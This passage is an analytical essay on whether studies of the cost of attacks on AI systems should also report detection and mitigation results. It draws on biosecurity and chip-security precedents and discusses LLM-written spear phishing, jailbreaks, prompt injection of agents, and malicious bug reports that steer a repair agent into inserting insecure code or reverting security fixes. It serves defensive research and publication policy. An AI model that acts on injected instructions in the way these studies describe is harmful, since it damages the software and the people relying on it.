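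The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that both papers report their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS passed this advice to the authors and to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. The advice was not binding, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The government also promised to find a way for people with a legitimate need to see the full papers.

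That arrangement was essential, because laboratories that track influenza in birds might have been able to use the details to recognise dangerous strains. But the government did not have it ready when the board met again in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) lists complex legal questions among the obstacles. Without a system like the tiered access biologists now use for DNA-screening data, the practical choice was to publish the details or withhold them from almost everyone. Participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February had preferred delaying the complete papers to publishing redacted ones.

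By March both teams had revised their papers and presented more data. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations might help surveillance, and they worried that American redactions would damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating.

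The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could still enable misuse in the near future. They also doubted the promised benefits, because natural viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. This objection matters because defenders lose little when a restriction withholds information they couldn't have used. Neither side could measure how much the delay had hindered surveillance laboratories, so the vote depended partly on how much each member expected those laboratories to improve.

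The US government accepted the majority's advice in April. The Dutch government had separately required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to the journal, and it granted one that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both without redactions.

The board had changed its advice partly because it understood the results better, so the case doesn't show that restriction was a mistake from the start. If its first reading had been correct, a few months of delay would have been a minor drawback. But the board expected redaction to work alongside controlled access, and it recommended redaction before anyone had built a system to provide that access.

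The board's general test is useful outside biology. It favours unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm soon, or the possible harm is so great that no benefit could justify it. Publishing a working jailbreak that gives reliable help with a biological weapon could fail this test, but publishing only its price probably would not.

### A virus for $100,000

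In the horsepox case, the price itself caused concern. A team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta assembled the virus from DNA made to order by a commercial supplier. Horsepox is not known to cause serious illness in people, but it is related to smallpox, which WHO declared eradicated in 1980. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which supported the research, hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

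Evans told a WHO committee about the work in 2016. The committee's report noted that the work had not required exceptional knowledge or much money or time. In July 2017, six months before the paper appeared, the news department of *Science* reported a cost of about $100,000. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the journal's committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

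Critics, among them the biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz, argued that the work made it easier to recreate smallpox and questioned whether a new vaccine justified it. They thought the low price made matters worse because it suggested that a small group could carry out the project. Evans replied that the risk had always existed and that governments needed to recognise it. WHO was debating whether to destroy the last laboratory stocks of smallpox, but destroying them would make less difference if someone could order the virus in pieces.

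The $100,000 is what specialists in poxviruses spent on making a different virus in a well-equipped laboratory, so it isn't an attack cost either. It also presumably leaves out most of the value of their training. Headlines repeated the price without these conditions, which would have made it less alarming. The same is likely to happen to any cost published on its own.

A figure like this one probably does the most good when it reaches people who can act on it, such as the companies that screen DNA orders and the officials who oversee them. Evans had already told WHO, so supporters of restriction can reasonably ask what anyone else gained from it. One answer is that screening was largely voluntary in most countries, and the public can't press governments to require it without knowing about the risk.

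### Two chips in court

Companies have also asked courts to restrict publication. In 2008 the chipmaker NXP tried to stop Radboud University Nijmegen from publishing a paper on the Mifare Classic, a chip used in public transport cards and building passes around the world. The university had announced a weakness in the chip that March. According to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008), NXP argued that the details would help criminals, and its director Fred Rausch complained to a news agency that the paper would appear before the company had time to take extra security measures.

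A court in Arnhem refused the injunction on 18 July. The court held that a ban would violate the researcher's freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. A press report quoted in the UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008) says the judge required an urgent and obvious threat to society before limiting that freedom. The court also blamed any damage to NXP on the sale of a flawed chip, not on the article describing the flaw. The full paper, *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, appeared at a conference in Málaga that October.

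NXP's complaint about time was reasonable, because replacing millions of cards and readers takes much longer than updating software. Transport companies had about seven months between the university's announcement and the paper's publication, which was more than twice Project Zero's usual 90 days but still too little to replace a national system. However, NXP could not give a date by which every customer would be safe, so a ban lasting until then might never have ended.

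Flavio Garcia, who co-wrote that paper, faced a similar claim in England five years later, with the opposite result. Garcia, then at the University of Birmingham, and two Radboud researchers, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege, had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip car makers used in immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key. The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present their findings. Volkswagen learned of the work much later and went to court.

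In *Volkswagen v Garcia*, the High Court granted a temporary injunction in June 2013. Mr Justice Birss recognised the high value of academic free speech but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. The researchers had declined to publish a redacted version. Volkswagen's claim also differed from NXP's in alleging a breach of confidence. The researchers had worked out the chip's secret algorithm from a program on sale online, and the judge thought they should have suspected where the program's makers got it.

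The paper came out in August 2015, after the parties settled, with one sentence removed. For two years the injunction had kept the analysis from car owners, insurers and other researchers. It may also have hidden the analysis from some thieves, though anyone could still buy the program the researchers had studied. The delay gave Volkswagen and other manufacturers time to choose better chips for new models, but it helped owners of existing cars much less, because most of those cars would still have the old chip when the paper appeared.

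If removing one sentence made the paper acceptable in 2015, a similar cut might have been enough in 2013. The researchers' refusal to redact therefore probably contributed to the delay, although Volkswagen originally wanted to remove much more. A neutral expert who could recommend a specific cut might have prevented most of the two-year delay.

### Who ends a restriction

Of these cases, only the Volkswagen injunction held a paper back for more than a few months. In the others, editors made the final decision. A group of scientific journals had agreed in 2003 to review dual-use papers for security risks, but they rarely found a reason to intervene. In a June 2005 talk, *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals*, *Nature* editor Campbell reported that editors at the American Society for Microbiology had checked more than 500 manuscripts on dangerous pathogens and toxins and withheld none.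 PNAS had seen more than 100 papers that mentioned the most dangerous group of these agents, and the milk paper was the first it delayed.

We can't tell from these counts whether the papers were harmless or the editors too lenient. Editors want to publish interesting work, and they seldom see secret intelligence about who might misuse it. Officials do see it, but they face more criticism for an attack that follows a publication than for a vaccine or repair that never gets made because they blocked a paper. An independent panel with members from both groups would have less reason to favor either publication or restriction. NSABB was partly such a panel, but it couldn't enforce its advice.

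Somebody also has to decide when the restriction ends. The H5N1 advice ended because a board met again, and the Volkswagen injunction ended because the parties settled. Neither restriction started with a publication date. The developers' bounty agreements keep some jailbreaks confidential indefinitely, with no point at which an outsider reconsiders the decision. A restriction on an attack study could set a review date and name the person who has to justify an extension. That person could check whether a fix has arrived, whether other researchers have published the same result, and which defenders have had access.

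### US policy on dangerous biology

By the time a paper reaches an editor, the researchers have done the experiment and several people know the result, so US policy has moved towards deciding before the work begins. In March 2012, as the board was reconsidering the H5N1 papers, the government introduced a policy requiring agencies to review certain research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If other precautions were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop paying for it.

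A broader policy followed in May 2024. It covered more pathogens and made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying risky projects, including work that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Institutions had to submit plans for reducing the risks, and a federal department had to review proposals for the most dangerous work before funding them.

On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to pause federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. The term broadly means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The order also ended funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China and Iran. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The White House science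 office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

Funding rules of this kind would not have covered two of the three biology cases. Wein and Liu used mathematics and never handled a toxin, and Evans worked in Canada with support from a private company. To address the second gap, the 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal funding and suggested that new legislation might be necessary.

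An AI attack study would be even harder to stop in advance. Government scientists can recognise a proposal to alter bird flu before the work starts, but a researcher testing a chatbot may not know a finding is dangerous until they see the model's output. Chatbot testing also needs no special laboratory and often no grant.

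## The case for publishing attack costs only with defence results

A company that reads that an attack costs 35 cents learns that criminals can afford it, but not whether its own filter would catch the attack or what would stop it. Supporters of paired reports think that an author who shows an attack is cheap should also report how often defenders detect it, which defences reduce it, and how much money, how many false alarms and how much lost usefulness those defences involve. Researchers can also embargo a paired report or leave the attack method out of it.

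Under the strict form of this position, researchers may not publish an attack's cost without a tested defence. Under the moderate form, they should report their defence results or say plainly that they have none.

The strict form gives researchers a strong reason to work on defences, because they can't publish the attack without one. But it would have delayed some useful warnings. Souly and colleagues left defences against poisoned training data to future work, so companies would have had to wait to learn that 250 documents might be enough to poison a model.

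A strict rule that attack costs be published only with defence results is easier to defend if results from failed defences count. A report that three filters failed is useful to anyone who was about to buy one of them. If the defence had to work, researchers could never publish the cost of an attack that nobody can stop, even though users would have good reason to avoid the system.

The moderate form doesn't require authors to withhold anything. Its main weakness is that they can satisfy it with a single sentence, but that sentence is still useful because a reader who learns that nobody has tested a defence won't assume that an ordinary filter would be enough.

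### The price of a phishing email

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) comes close to a paired report. In spear phishing, a fraudster sends a message tailored to one person to trick them into giving up a password or other valuable information. For the study, five language models wrote 17,916 such emails based on public Instagram posts from 200 accounts, but none were sent.

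The study reports that each email cost between $0.002 and $0.004 to generate, but its own data suggest that this is too low for at least one model. GPT-4 used an average of about 553 input tokens and 208 output tokens per email. At the study's example prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, that comes to about 1.2 cents, or three to six times the published figure. Cheaper models may explain the lower range, but the study also claims that even the most expensive setting cost less than one cent.

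A fraudster would hardly notice the difference, since a thousand emails would cost $12 instead of at most $4. Neither figure is an attack cost, because a phishing attack succeeds only when the recipient gives something up. If one recipient in a hundred did so, each success would cost $1.20 at 1.2 cents per email. The attacker would also have to collect the posts and get the emails past spam filters. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues expect delivery to be the main difficulty now that writing the emails is cheap.

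Testing the emails on the people they were written for would have been unethical, so the team asked 70 other people to rate a selection of emails. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI-written emails scored an average of 2.75, and real phishing emails collected by an industry group scored 4.44. The people who rated the AI-written emails gave genuine office emails 3.11, so they found the AI-written ones slightly less suspicious. These ratings can't be converted into a success rate, but they suggest that an employer shouldn't rely on staff to spot such emails, which the attack's cost alone couldn't show.

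### What the detection rates add

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also tested three safety filters, small language models that read a request to the AI system and judge whether it is harmful before the system writes an email. The table gives the share of 1,750 malicious requests that each filter flagged.

| Filter | Default settings | With a written policy | With evidence required for each warning sign |
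|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 12.1% | 84.3% | 69.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 19.2% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0% | 92.7% | 82.5% |

The written policy described the warning signs of this kind of phishing and included three examples. For the results in the last column, the filter had to give evidence for its judgement on each warning sign before giving a verdict.

A company that runs a chatbot would learn from the price alone only that it should expect many such requests. It would learn from the detection rates that a filter on default settings would miss most of them, but might catch most of them if somebody wrote down what to look for. The rates also show that requiring evidence improved one filter and made the other two worse, so the company should test any such change on its own system.

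Attack costs and defence results are also more useful together. Suppose a filter blocks 96% of malicious requests and the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the attacker needs 25 attempts on average, which raises the cost of an email from 1.2 cents to about 30 cents at most. That is still cheap, so blocking requests one at a time won't deter many fraudsters. But the company has also received about 24 warnings about the same customer, and closing the account might do much more than blocking another request.

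These rates don't help every defender. Two of the five models, Gemma and LLaMA, are open-weight, and an attacker who runs one privately can leave out the filter. An employer also can't tell from the table whether its spam filter would catch the finished email, because the team left email filters to future work. A headline that AI phishing costs a cent and that filters catch 96% of it would falsely reassure that employer.

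The study gives no false-positive rate for the three filters. This is a serious omission, because a policy that lists more warning signs will probably flag more honest requests too. It might flag a customer who asks for a birthday message in a friend's style. The team could have measured the rate, because it had prepared 2,000 harmless requests based on office emails from the energy company Enron.

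It used those requests to train and test a separate detector, which caught 168 of 175 malicious requests and flagged none of 200 harmless ones. The detector could still raise many false alarms in real use. If its true false-positive rate were 1.5%, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 200 harmless requests, but it would raise 15,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million harmless requests daily. The test was also probably easier than real use. All the malicious requests were GPT-4's variations on the same 35 originals, so the detector had probably been trained on requests very similar to those in the test.

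Another version of the detector examined incomplete requests so that it could step in before an attacker finished. It caught 97% of the malicious fragments but wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. A company can use these rates to decide whether earlier detection is worth the extra complaints. Nobody revised the requests after learning what the detector blocked, so the experiment didn't test adaptive attacks in the usual sense, although the team presents it as a test against adaptive attackers.

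### How often researchers report a defence

Nobody seems to have counted how many attack-cost studies include defence results. Two audits of related research suggest that the practice is uncommon.

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers that present autonomous hacking agents, AI systems that choose and carry out the steps of a break-in themselves. They found 35 in Scopus, an academic publication database, and the other 19 among works that cited two early papers in the field, one of them their own. Happe scored each paper on 11 aspects of research ethics, such as whether it recognised dual use and whether it advised defenders. Two language models then scored the same papers, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

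Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) recognised dual use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Forty-nine described precautions that protected the experiment, such as running the agent on an isolated network. Those precautions prevent accidents in the laboratory but don't help anyone a criminal later attacks with the same agent.

The audit didn't require a concrete countermeasure to be a tested defence. Four of the eight papers qualified because their authors withheld the code for security reasons or restricted access to it. The other four gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers, and 13 more papers gave only generic advice, such as keeping systems well secured. The audit didn't record whether anyone had tested the advice. At most, the 17 papers that gave advice, 31% of the 54, could have met the strict form, and the true share is probably much lower.

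Withholding code doesn't seem to make authors more likely to help defenders. Happe and Cito split the papers into 27 that released code or prompts and 27 that did not. Counting generic advice as a countermeasure, 41% of the first group reported one, compared with 26% of the second. This might suggest that authors who withhold their tools feel they have already done enough.

That would be unfair to the authors who withheld their code deliberately. Of the 27 papers in the second group, only four restricted access on purpose. The other 23 did not include a statement about release, so their authors may have kept the code private for reasons unrelated to safety. The audit's published totals imply that three of the four also gave generic advice, compared with three of the 23. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that authors who think carefully about release also tend to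 think about defence.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) looked at security research on language technology more broadly. The team chose 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024, by searching the ACL Anthology, an archive of research in that field, for "security" together with the names of common types of attack. To check for coordinated disclosure, they read the sections most likely to mention it and then searched for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company".

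They found that practices such as responsible disclosure and minimising harm were not widely adopted. They could detect only what authors wrote down, so they would have missed a researcher who warned a company without mentioning it. Some of the papers also proposed defences, and others may have concerned research models with no company to warn. Coordinated disclosure also differs from a paired report, because a researcher can warn a company privately and still publish nothing that helps its customers.

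Neither audit specifically sampled attack-cost studies. Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks and papers that only measured what models could do, and Lent and colleagues selected papers by type of attack. Researchers who think about cost may be more likely to test defences. For example, the MetaPI team spent more on testing defences than on generating attacks, and the milk-supply study gave the price of a test for the toxin.

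### What conferences require

Security conferences have begun to set stricter ethics rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six major conferences, all of which may reject papers that don't comply. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Authors must include an ethics section, identify who could be affected, weigh the benefits against the harms and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also list their mitigations or, if they offer none, the unmitigated risks.

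This last rule is close to the moderate form of pairing. The other conferences ask for less. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an ethics section, but requires or encourages mitigations only in some cases. ACM CCS applies its ethics rules only to papers that raise ethical questions, and refers those authors to USENIX for the details. NDSS tells authors to anticipate harm from publication as well as from the research itself. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give only a sentence or two of guidance and do not require mitigations.

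None of these rules, as Happe and Cito summarise them, requires a detection rate or the cost of a mitigation. The audit also counts laboratory precautions and restrictions on code as "mitigation", along with advice to defenders. An author could presumably list an isolated test network and a decision to keep the code private without giving defenders anything they can use.

Happe and Cito doubt that documentation rules will produce defences, since authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might be harmed. An earlier study of impact statements at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, led them to the same concern. They would ask authors directly how they had restricted access to their tools and how defenders could protect themselves. They would also have authors report any bypass of a model's safeguards to the company that makes the model. Nine of the 54 papers used such a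 bypass, and none mentioned reporting it.

Their data give the rules a little more support than this. Of the papers that recognised dual use, 52% offered at least generic advice or another countermeasure, compared with 9% of the rest. Requiring authors to write about misuse might prompt some to help defenders, but authors who raise the subject voluntarily probably care more about it than those required to by a conference. Concrete countermeasures appeared in 23% of the papers that recognised dual use and 4% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small.

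Most of the 54 papers were written before the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether the rules work. USENIX's requirement may do more than Happe and Cito expect if reviewers enforce it. An author who has to admit that a risk is unmitigated has a good reason to try a defence first, because reviewers can reject the paper.

### Defences that fail later

The most serious objection to publishing attack costs only with defence results is that a hurried defence misleads people. In *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) offers no defence against Past2Harm, a jailbreak for image generators, partly for this reason. Mukhopadhyay argues that an untested defence would suggest the problem was solved, and might draw researchers towards one solution before anyone understood the flaw properly.

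Mukhopadhyay concedes that this leaves the work of mitigation to the companies that make the models. The same paper recommends several untested measures to defenders, so readers get untested defences anyway. The objection is a good reason to label untested ideas clearly, but not to avoid testing them, since a proper test would remove the problem.

A quick test of a defence can also mislead. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) attacked four AI tools that check software for security flaws. The attacks succeeded 91% to 100% of the time, and about 30 queries were enough to reach roughly 90% on every tool. They then tested four defences. One of these, a set of written instructions, cut the initial success rate on one tool from 82% to 51%. But after five rounds in which the attacker could revise the attack, the rate was 91%, compared with 97% without the defence.

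The instructions made very little difference to a persistent attacker, but a researcher who stopped after the initial test would have reported that they prevented more than a third of successful attacks. On another tool, the attacker did slightly better against the instructions than against no defence. The most effective defence was a separate filter that screened the material before the tool read it, and fewer than 3% of attacks got past. However, Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested that filter only on attacks they had already developed, so it too might stop fewer attacks once an attacker adapts to it.

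Tests of new defences often overstate how well they work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. Most of the original tests had found that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Those defences were the main subject of their papers, and an attack researcher who adds a defence at the last minute to satisfy a rule is unlikely to test it more thoroughly.

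The strict form makes this worse, because it rewards authors for finding any defence that reviewers will accept. Under the moderate form, they have less reason to exaggerate, because they can report that a filter stopped 96% of the original attacks and that nobody has yet tried to get around it. A defender should treat 96% as the best result to hope for, and can budget for a second layer of protection.

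Wu and Nita-Rotaru show that a paper can include this kind of detail and remain manageable. They present failed defences alongside successful ones and explain which results allowed the attacker to adapt. In their ethics section, they cite the tested mitigations as one way they reduced the risk of publishing. They also discuss the people affected, the possible harms and the decision to publish, which USENIX's rules also cover.

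### The time a defence takes

Waiting for defence results can also delay a warning. Mukhopadhyay argues that the safety community gains more from a prompt, well-documented report than from a fuller evaluation that arrives six months later. This argument is most persuasive when attackers already know about the flaw. Google Project Zero gives companies only seven days in that situation, and few researchers could develop and test a new defence in a week.

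Running an existing filter on attacks that a researcher has already collected should usually be much quicker than designing a new one. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, for example, tested filters that other people had built, and the MetaPI team's defence tests cost about $87. It is reasonable to expect most authors to test an existing filter, but not to expect a new defence in every attack paper.

Researchers can't obtain some defence results, however long they wait. Someone who tests a commercial chatbot can see whether it refuses a request but usually can't see whether the company's monitoring system raised an alarm, so only the company knows its detection rate. If the strict form required that rate, a company could block an embarrassing study by refusing to provide it.

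The moderate form avoids this by letting the author publish without the number and state that the company declined to give it. Customers can then ask the company for it. An author with an urgent finding can also publish the cost, state that nobody has tested a defence, and add results later. The initial warning will probably get more attention than the later results, so that statement has to appear next to the cost and not in an appendix.

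### Attack specialists as defenders

The remaining objection is that people who are good at attacks may be poor at defence. Finding one way through a filter takes different skills from running it for thousands of customers without annoying them. An attack specialist testing defences may choose unsuitable settings or leave out the products that most companies use.

In the phishing study, LlamaGuard flagged none of the 1,750 malicious requests on what the team called its default settings, and 92.7% of them when given a written policy. Meta trained LlamaGuard to answer "safe" or "unsafe", but the team measured how likely it was to answer yes or no. The three examples in the policy may have shown it the expected form of answer. If so, part of the increase came from correcting the test, and a company that uses LlamaGuard as Meta intended might get a better result than 0% without any policy.

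Researchers can reduce such mistakes by asking a filter's developer to check the settings before publication. Wittmann and colleagues went further in their study of DNA screening by working with the software's makers on a fix. But a developer also wants its product to look good, so researchers should publish the settings and the results from before and after any changes the developer suggests.

Attack specialists also know how to revise an attack when a filter blocks it, a skill that defence research often lacks. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong because nobody had properly tried revising attacks against them. A specialist who can't design a good filter can still measure how long someone else's filter holds up and how much it raises the cost of the attack before it fails.

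## How to report attack cost, detection and mitigation together

An attack cost published on its own can understate the real cost by a factor of a thousand, because it leaves out what happens to an attacker who gets caught. A filter raises the cost in two ways. The attacker needs more attempts for each success, and may also lose something each time the filter catches an attempt, such as a paid account, or much more if the police become involved. Readers can estimate the combined effect if they have both the attack cost and the detection rate.

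### The cost of an undetected success

Suppose each attempt costs the attacker c and achieves its goal with probability p. A defence detects a share d of the attempts, and each detection costs the attacker another L. The attacker also spends F once on preparation and spreads that cost over N successes.

An attempt then costs c + dL on average, since the attacker loses L only when the defence detects it. The attempt is useful only if it succeeds and also escapes detection, which happens with probability p(1 − d). If one attempt in four meets both conditions, the attacker needs four attempts on average, and in general the number is 1 / (p(1 − d)). Multiplying the cost of an attempt by the number of attempts, and adding each success's share of the preparation, gives the expected cost per undetected success:

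F/N + (c + dL) / (p(1 − d))

Without detection, d is zero and the formula reduces to F/N + c/p, which is the usual attack cost, including failed attempts.

A hypothetical attack needs no preparation, costs two cents per attempt and works half the time. With no defence, each success costs four cents on average. If a filter detects and blocks half the attempts but nothing else happens to the attacker, the average number of attempts per success rises from two to four and the cost to eight cents. If each detection also costs the attacker $20, perhaps because the company closes a prepaid account, the average cost of a success rises to $40.08, since four attempts lead to two detections on average. A study that reported only the two cents per attempt and the 50% success rate would describe all three situations identically.

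If detection has no consequences for the attacker, it adds little to the cost of an attack until the detection rate is very high. Raising the rate from 50% to 90% multiplies the number of attempts by five, but this attack still costs only 40 cents. The phishing filter that blocked 96% of requests had the same weakness.

The loss L is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on the attacker. A criminal with a stock of stolen accounts loses almost nothing when one is closed, while an employee attacking their employer's system could lose their job. Researchers usually can't measure L, but they can publish the detection rate and let readers supply L for the attackers they worry about.

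### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. A filter that has flagged a text will probably flag it again, so resending it is unlikely to help, and a company that has caught a customer once may watch them more closely.

The $40 figure in the invented example also assumes that detection is independent of success. If the filter's 50% detection rate came from catching exactly the attempts that would have failed anyway, every success would go undetected and cost about $20. If it came from catching exactly the attempts that would have worked, the attacker would never get an undetected success at any price.

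It is reasonable to assume that a detected attempt gains the attacker nothing if a filter blocks the request before the model acts on it, but wrong if an alarm goes off after an agent has sent money.

The $40 estimate is most wrong when an attacker finds a method that the defence never detects. The $20 penalty then no longer applies, and a success costs four cents again. Even an undetected method that worked only once in a hundred attempts would cost just $2 per success. Spending $1,000 to find the four-cent method would pay for itself after about 25 successes. The $40 estimate therefore applies only to attackers who don't adapt.

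### Malicious bug reports

Some programmers now use language models to repair software automatically. The model reads a bug report, which anyone can submit on many projects, and writes a code change called a patch. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) tested malicious reports in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*. They generated 51 for private copies of five well-known Python projects and gave them to SWE-agent, a repair system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In 46 cases, the patch did what the attacker wanted.

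Generating a report cost about $0.0003. The best filter before repair was OpenAI's o4-mini with a short instruction to look for anything suspicious. It flagged 24 of the 51 reports (47%), at about $0.0027 per check. Each repair run cost about $0.87.

If a flagged report has no consequences for its sender, the formula gives a cost per undetected success of about 0.06 cents, compared with 0.03 cents without the filter, a negligible difference to an attacker. If the project also closed the sender's account and a replacement cost $1, the cost per undetected success would rise to about 99 cents, or 1,600 times as much. Doubling the detection rate to 94% without closing any accounts would raise it only to about half a cent. Przymus and colleagues point out that people already trade fake accounts on GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, so a researcher could look for a real price to replace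 the invented $1.

The 47% is an average over five kinds of report that the filter handled very differently.

| Aim of the report | Reports | Succeeded | Flagged by the best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the system do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Waste computing and reviewers' time | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Misuse the project's automated tests | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 |

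These counts allow a rough check on whether detection was independent of success. The filter missed 27 reports, and only five of the 51 failed, so between 22 and 27 reports both succeeded and escaped the filter. Assuming independence gives about 24, so the assumption has little effect on the overall figure. That figure would be a poor guide for an attacker with a particular aim, who faces the detection rate for one kind of report. But the sample is too small to estimate the rate for each kind precisely. A filter that caught 45% of reports like those in the top row would still miss all five about one time in 20.

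A defender deciding whether to buy a filter should compare its cost with the loss it prevents, not with what the attacker spends. Przymus and colleagues conclude that the costs favour attackers, because checking a report costs about ten times as much as generating one, and running a repair for it costs thousands of times as much. That comparison is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the filter is worth buying. One dollar pays for about 3,400 malicious reports, which would trigger roughly $2,900 of repair runs if nobody limited them. Screening those reports would cost about $9 and avoid nearly $1,400 of repairs.

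### Screening and false alarms

A project has to screen every report, malicious or not, at $0.00268 per check. The filter prevents a $0.87 repair run for 47% of malicious reports, saving an average of about 41 cents per malicious report. Ignoring false alarms, these savings cover the cost of screening once about 0.65% of reports, or one in 150, are malicious.

Przymus and colleagues also ran the filters on 100 genuine reports from one of the projects. The best filter wrongly flagged three, which suggests a false-positive rate of 3%, though with so few reports the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 8%. If 0.65% of reports are malicious, a project that receives 1,000 reports would get about three correct alarms and 30 false ones.

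Somebody then has to read the flagged reports. Suppose each takes one minute to read, which costs 50 cents at $30 an hour, and the reader then rejects the malicious reports and sends the genuine ones on for repair. The table compares three of the filters under these assumptions. A "structured" answer is one the model must give in a fixed format.

| Filter | Malicious reports flagged, of 51 | Genuine reports flagged, of 100 | Cost per check | Break-even share of malicious reports, ignoring review | Break-even share with 50-cent reviews |
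|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain answer | 12 | 34 | $0.00101 | 0.49% | 67% |
| o4-mini, plain answer | 24 | 3 | $0.00268 | 0.65% | 9.3% |
| o4-mini, structured answer | 18 | 1 | $0.00284 | 0.93% | 5.8% |

Including the cost of reviews reverses the ranking. GPT-4.1-mini flagged a larger share of the genuine reports than of the malicious ones, so it looks like the best value only when judged by price and detection rate. The structured version of o4-mini catches fewer attacks than the plain version but is still the better choice in this calculation. Przymus and colleagues also recommend structured answers because they produce so few false alarms. They argue that the one genuine report structured o4-mini flagged, a question about bypassing a security feature, deserved a second look.

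At $30 an hour, a review longer than about 1.75 minutes costs more than the repair run it prevents. Screening would then save money only if it prevented enough damage to cover the difference. If each malicious report that o4-mini stopped would otherwise have done $100 of harm on average, the plain version with one-minute reviews would break even when about one report in 2,700 was malicious. Choosing sensibly between these filters requires estimates of how common malicious reports are and how much harm they do, and the study measures neither.

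### Why published costs are hard to compare

Two studies that both report a cost per attack may be measuring different things, most obviously because they use different prices. Przymus and colleagues ran their attacking model on their own hardware and calculated the cost from list prices of 10 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. Their figures imply about 830 input and 710 output tokens per report. At the GPT-4 prices in the phishing study, which were exactly 100 times higher, the same report would cost three cents. A dollar comparison of the two studies would therefore reflect differences in prices as much as differences in the attacks. If studies report token counts, readers can apply any price.

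An attack can also be measured in arithmetic operations, which don't depend on prices. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the number of operations a model needs to process a text as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 3.5 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. But developers of commercial models seldom publish the number of parameters, and attackers pay for these models per token, so price is often the only practical measure.

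An operation count, like a price, can leave things out. The study's total is supposed to include the judge model, which has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens at a time, so one judgement should take about 32 trillion operations. The total reported for template attacks on Qwen2.5-7B is about 23 trillion, so the published figures seem to omit the judge. The omission would be harmless if real attackers judged the answers themselves, as they might, but readers need to know about it before comparing this total with another study's.

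The count also depends heavily on the attack. On one model without safety training, a template attack and an attack computed from the model's internals both eventually succeeded on every request, but the computed attack needed 6.4 times as much computing to succeed on half of them. Moving from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion multiplied the computing needed by 20 for the computed attack but by only 2.8 for the template attack. Attackers will generally choose the method that needs less computing, so 2.8 is the better measure of the protection a larger model provides.

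Published figures differ most in how they treat preparation. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou et al., 2026) reports that generating an attack on an agent costs less than $0.0001. This covers only the final stage, after the attacking system has learned from earlier attempts. In one of the two benchmarks, it learned from 1,600 training cases before it faced 200 test cases. If each training case cost $0.001 (an invented figure), preparation would cost $1.60, or $0.008 per test case, which is at least 80 times the published cost. For an attacker with 16,000 targets, the same $1.60 would add only $0.0001 per target.

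Preparation can also raise the success rate. In *S1-EC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked small models that choose between fixed options for an agent, such as whether to allow a payment. On one benchmark, practising on 50 tasks beforehand raised the success rate from 36% to 70.5%. Averaged over four benchmarks, their method used 687 tokens per task, while a rival method that refines each attack separately used about 1,195 and succeeded much less often. That is roughly 950 tokens per success, against 4,300 for the rival, not counting the practice. If the practice took a million tokens, also an invented figure, the new method would use fewer tokens overall only after about 300 successes.

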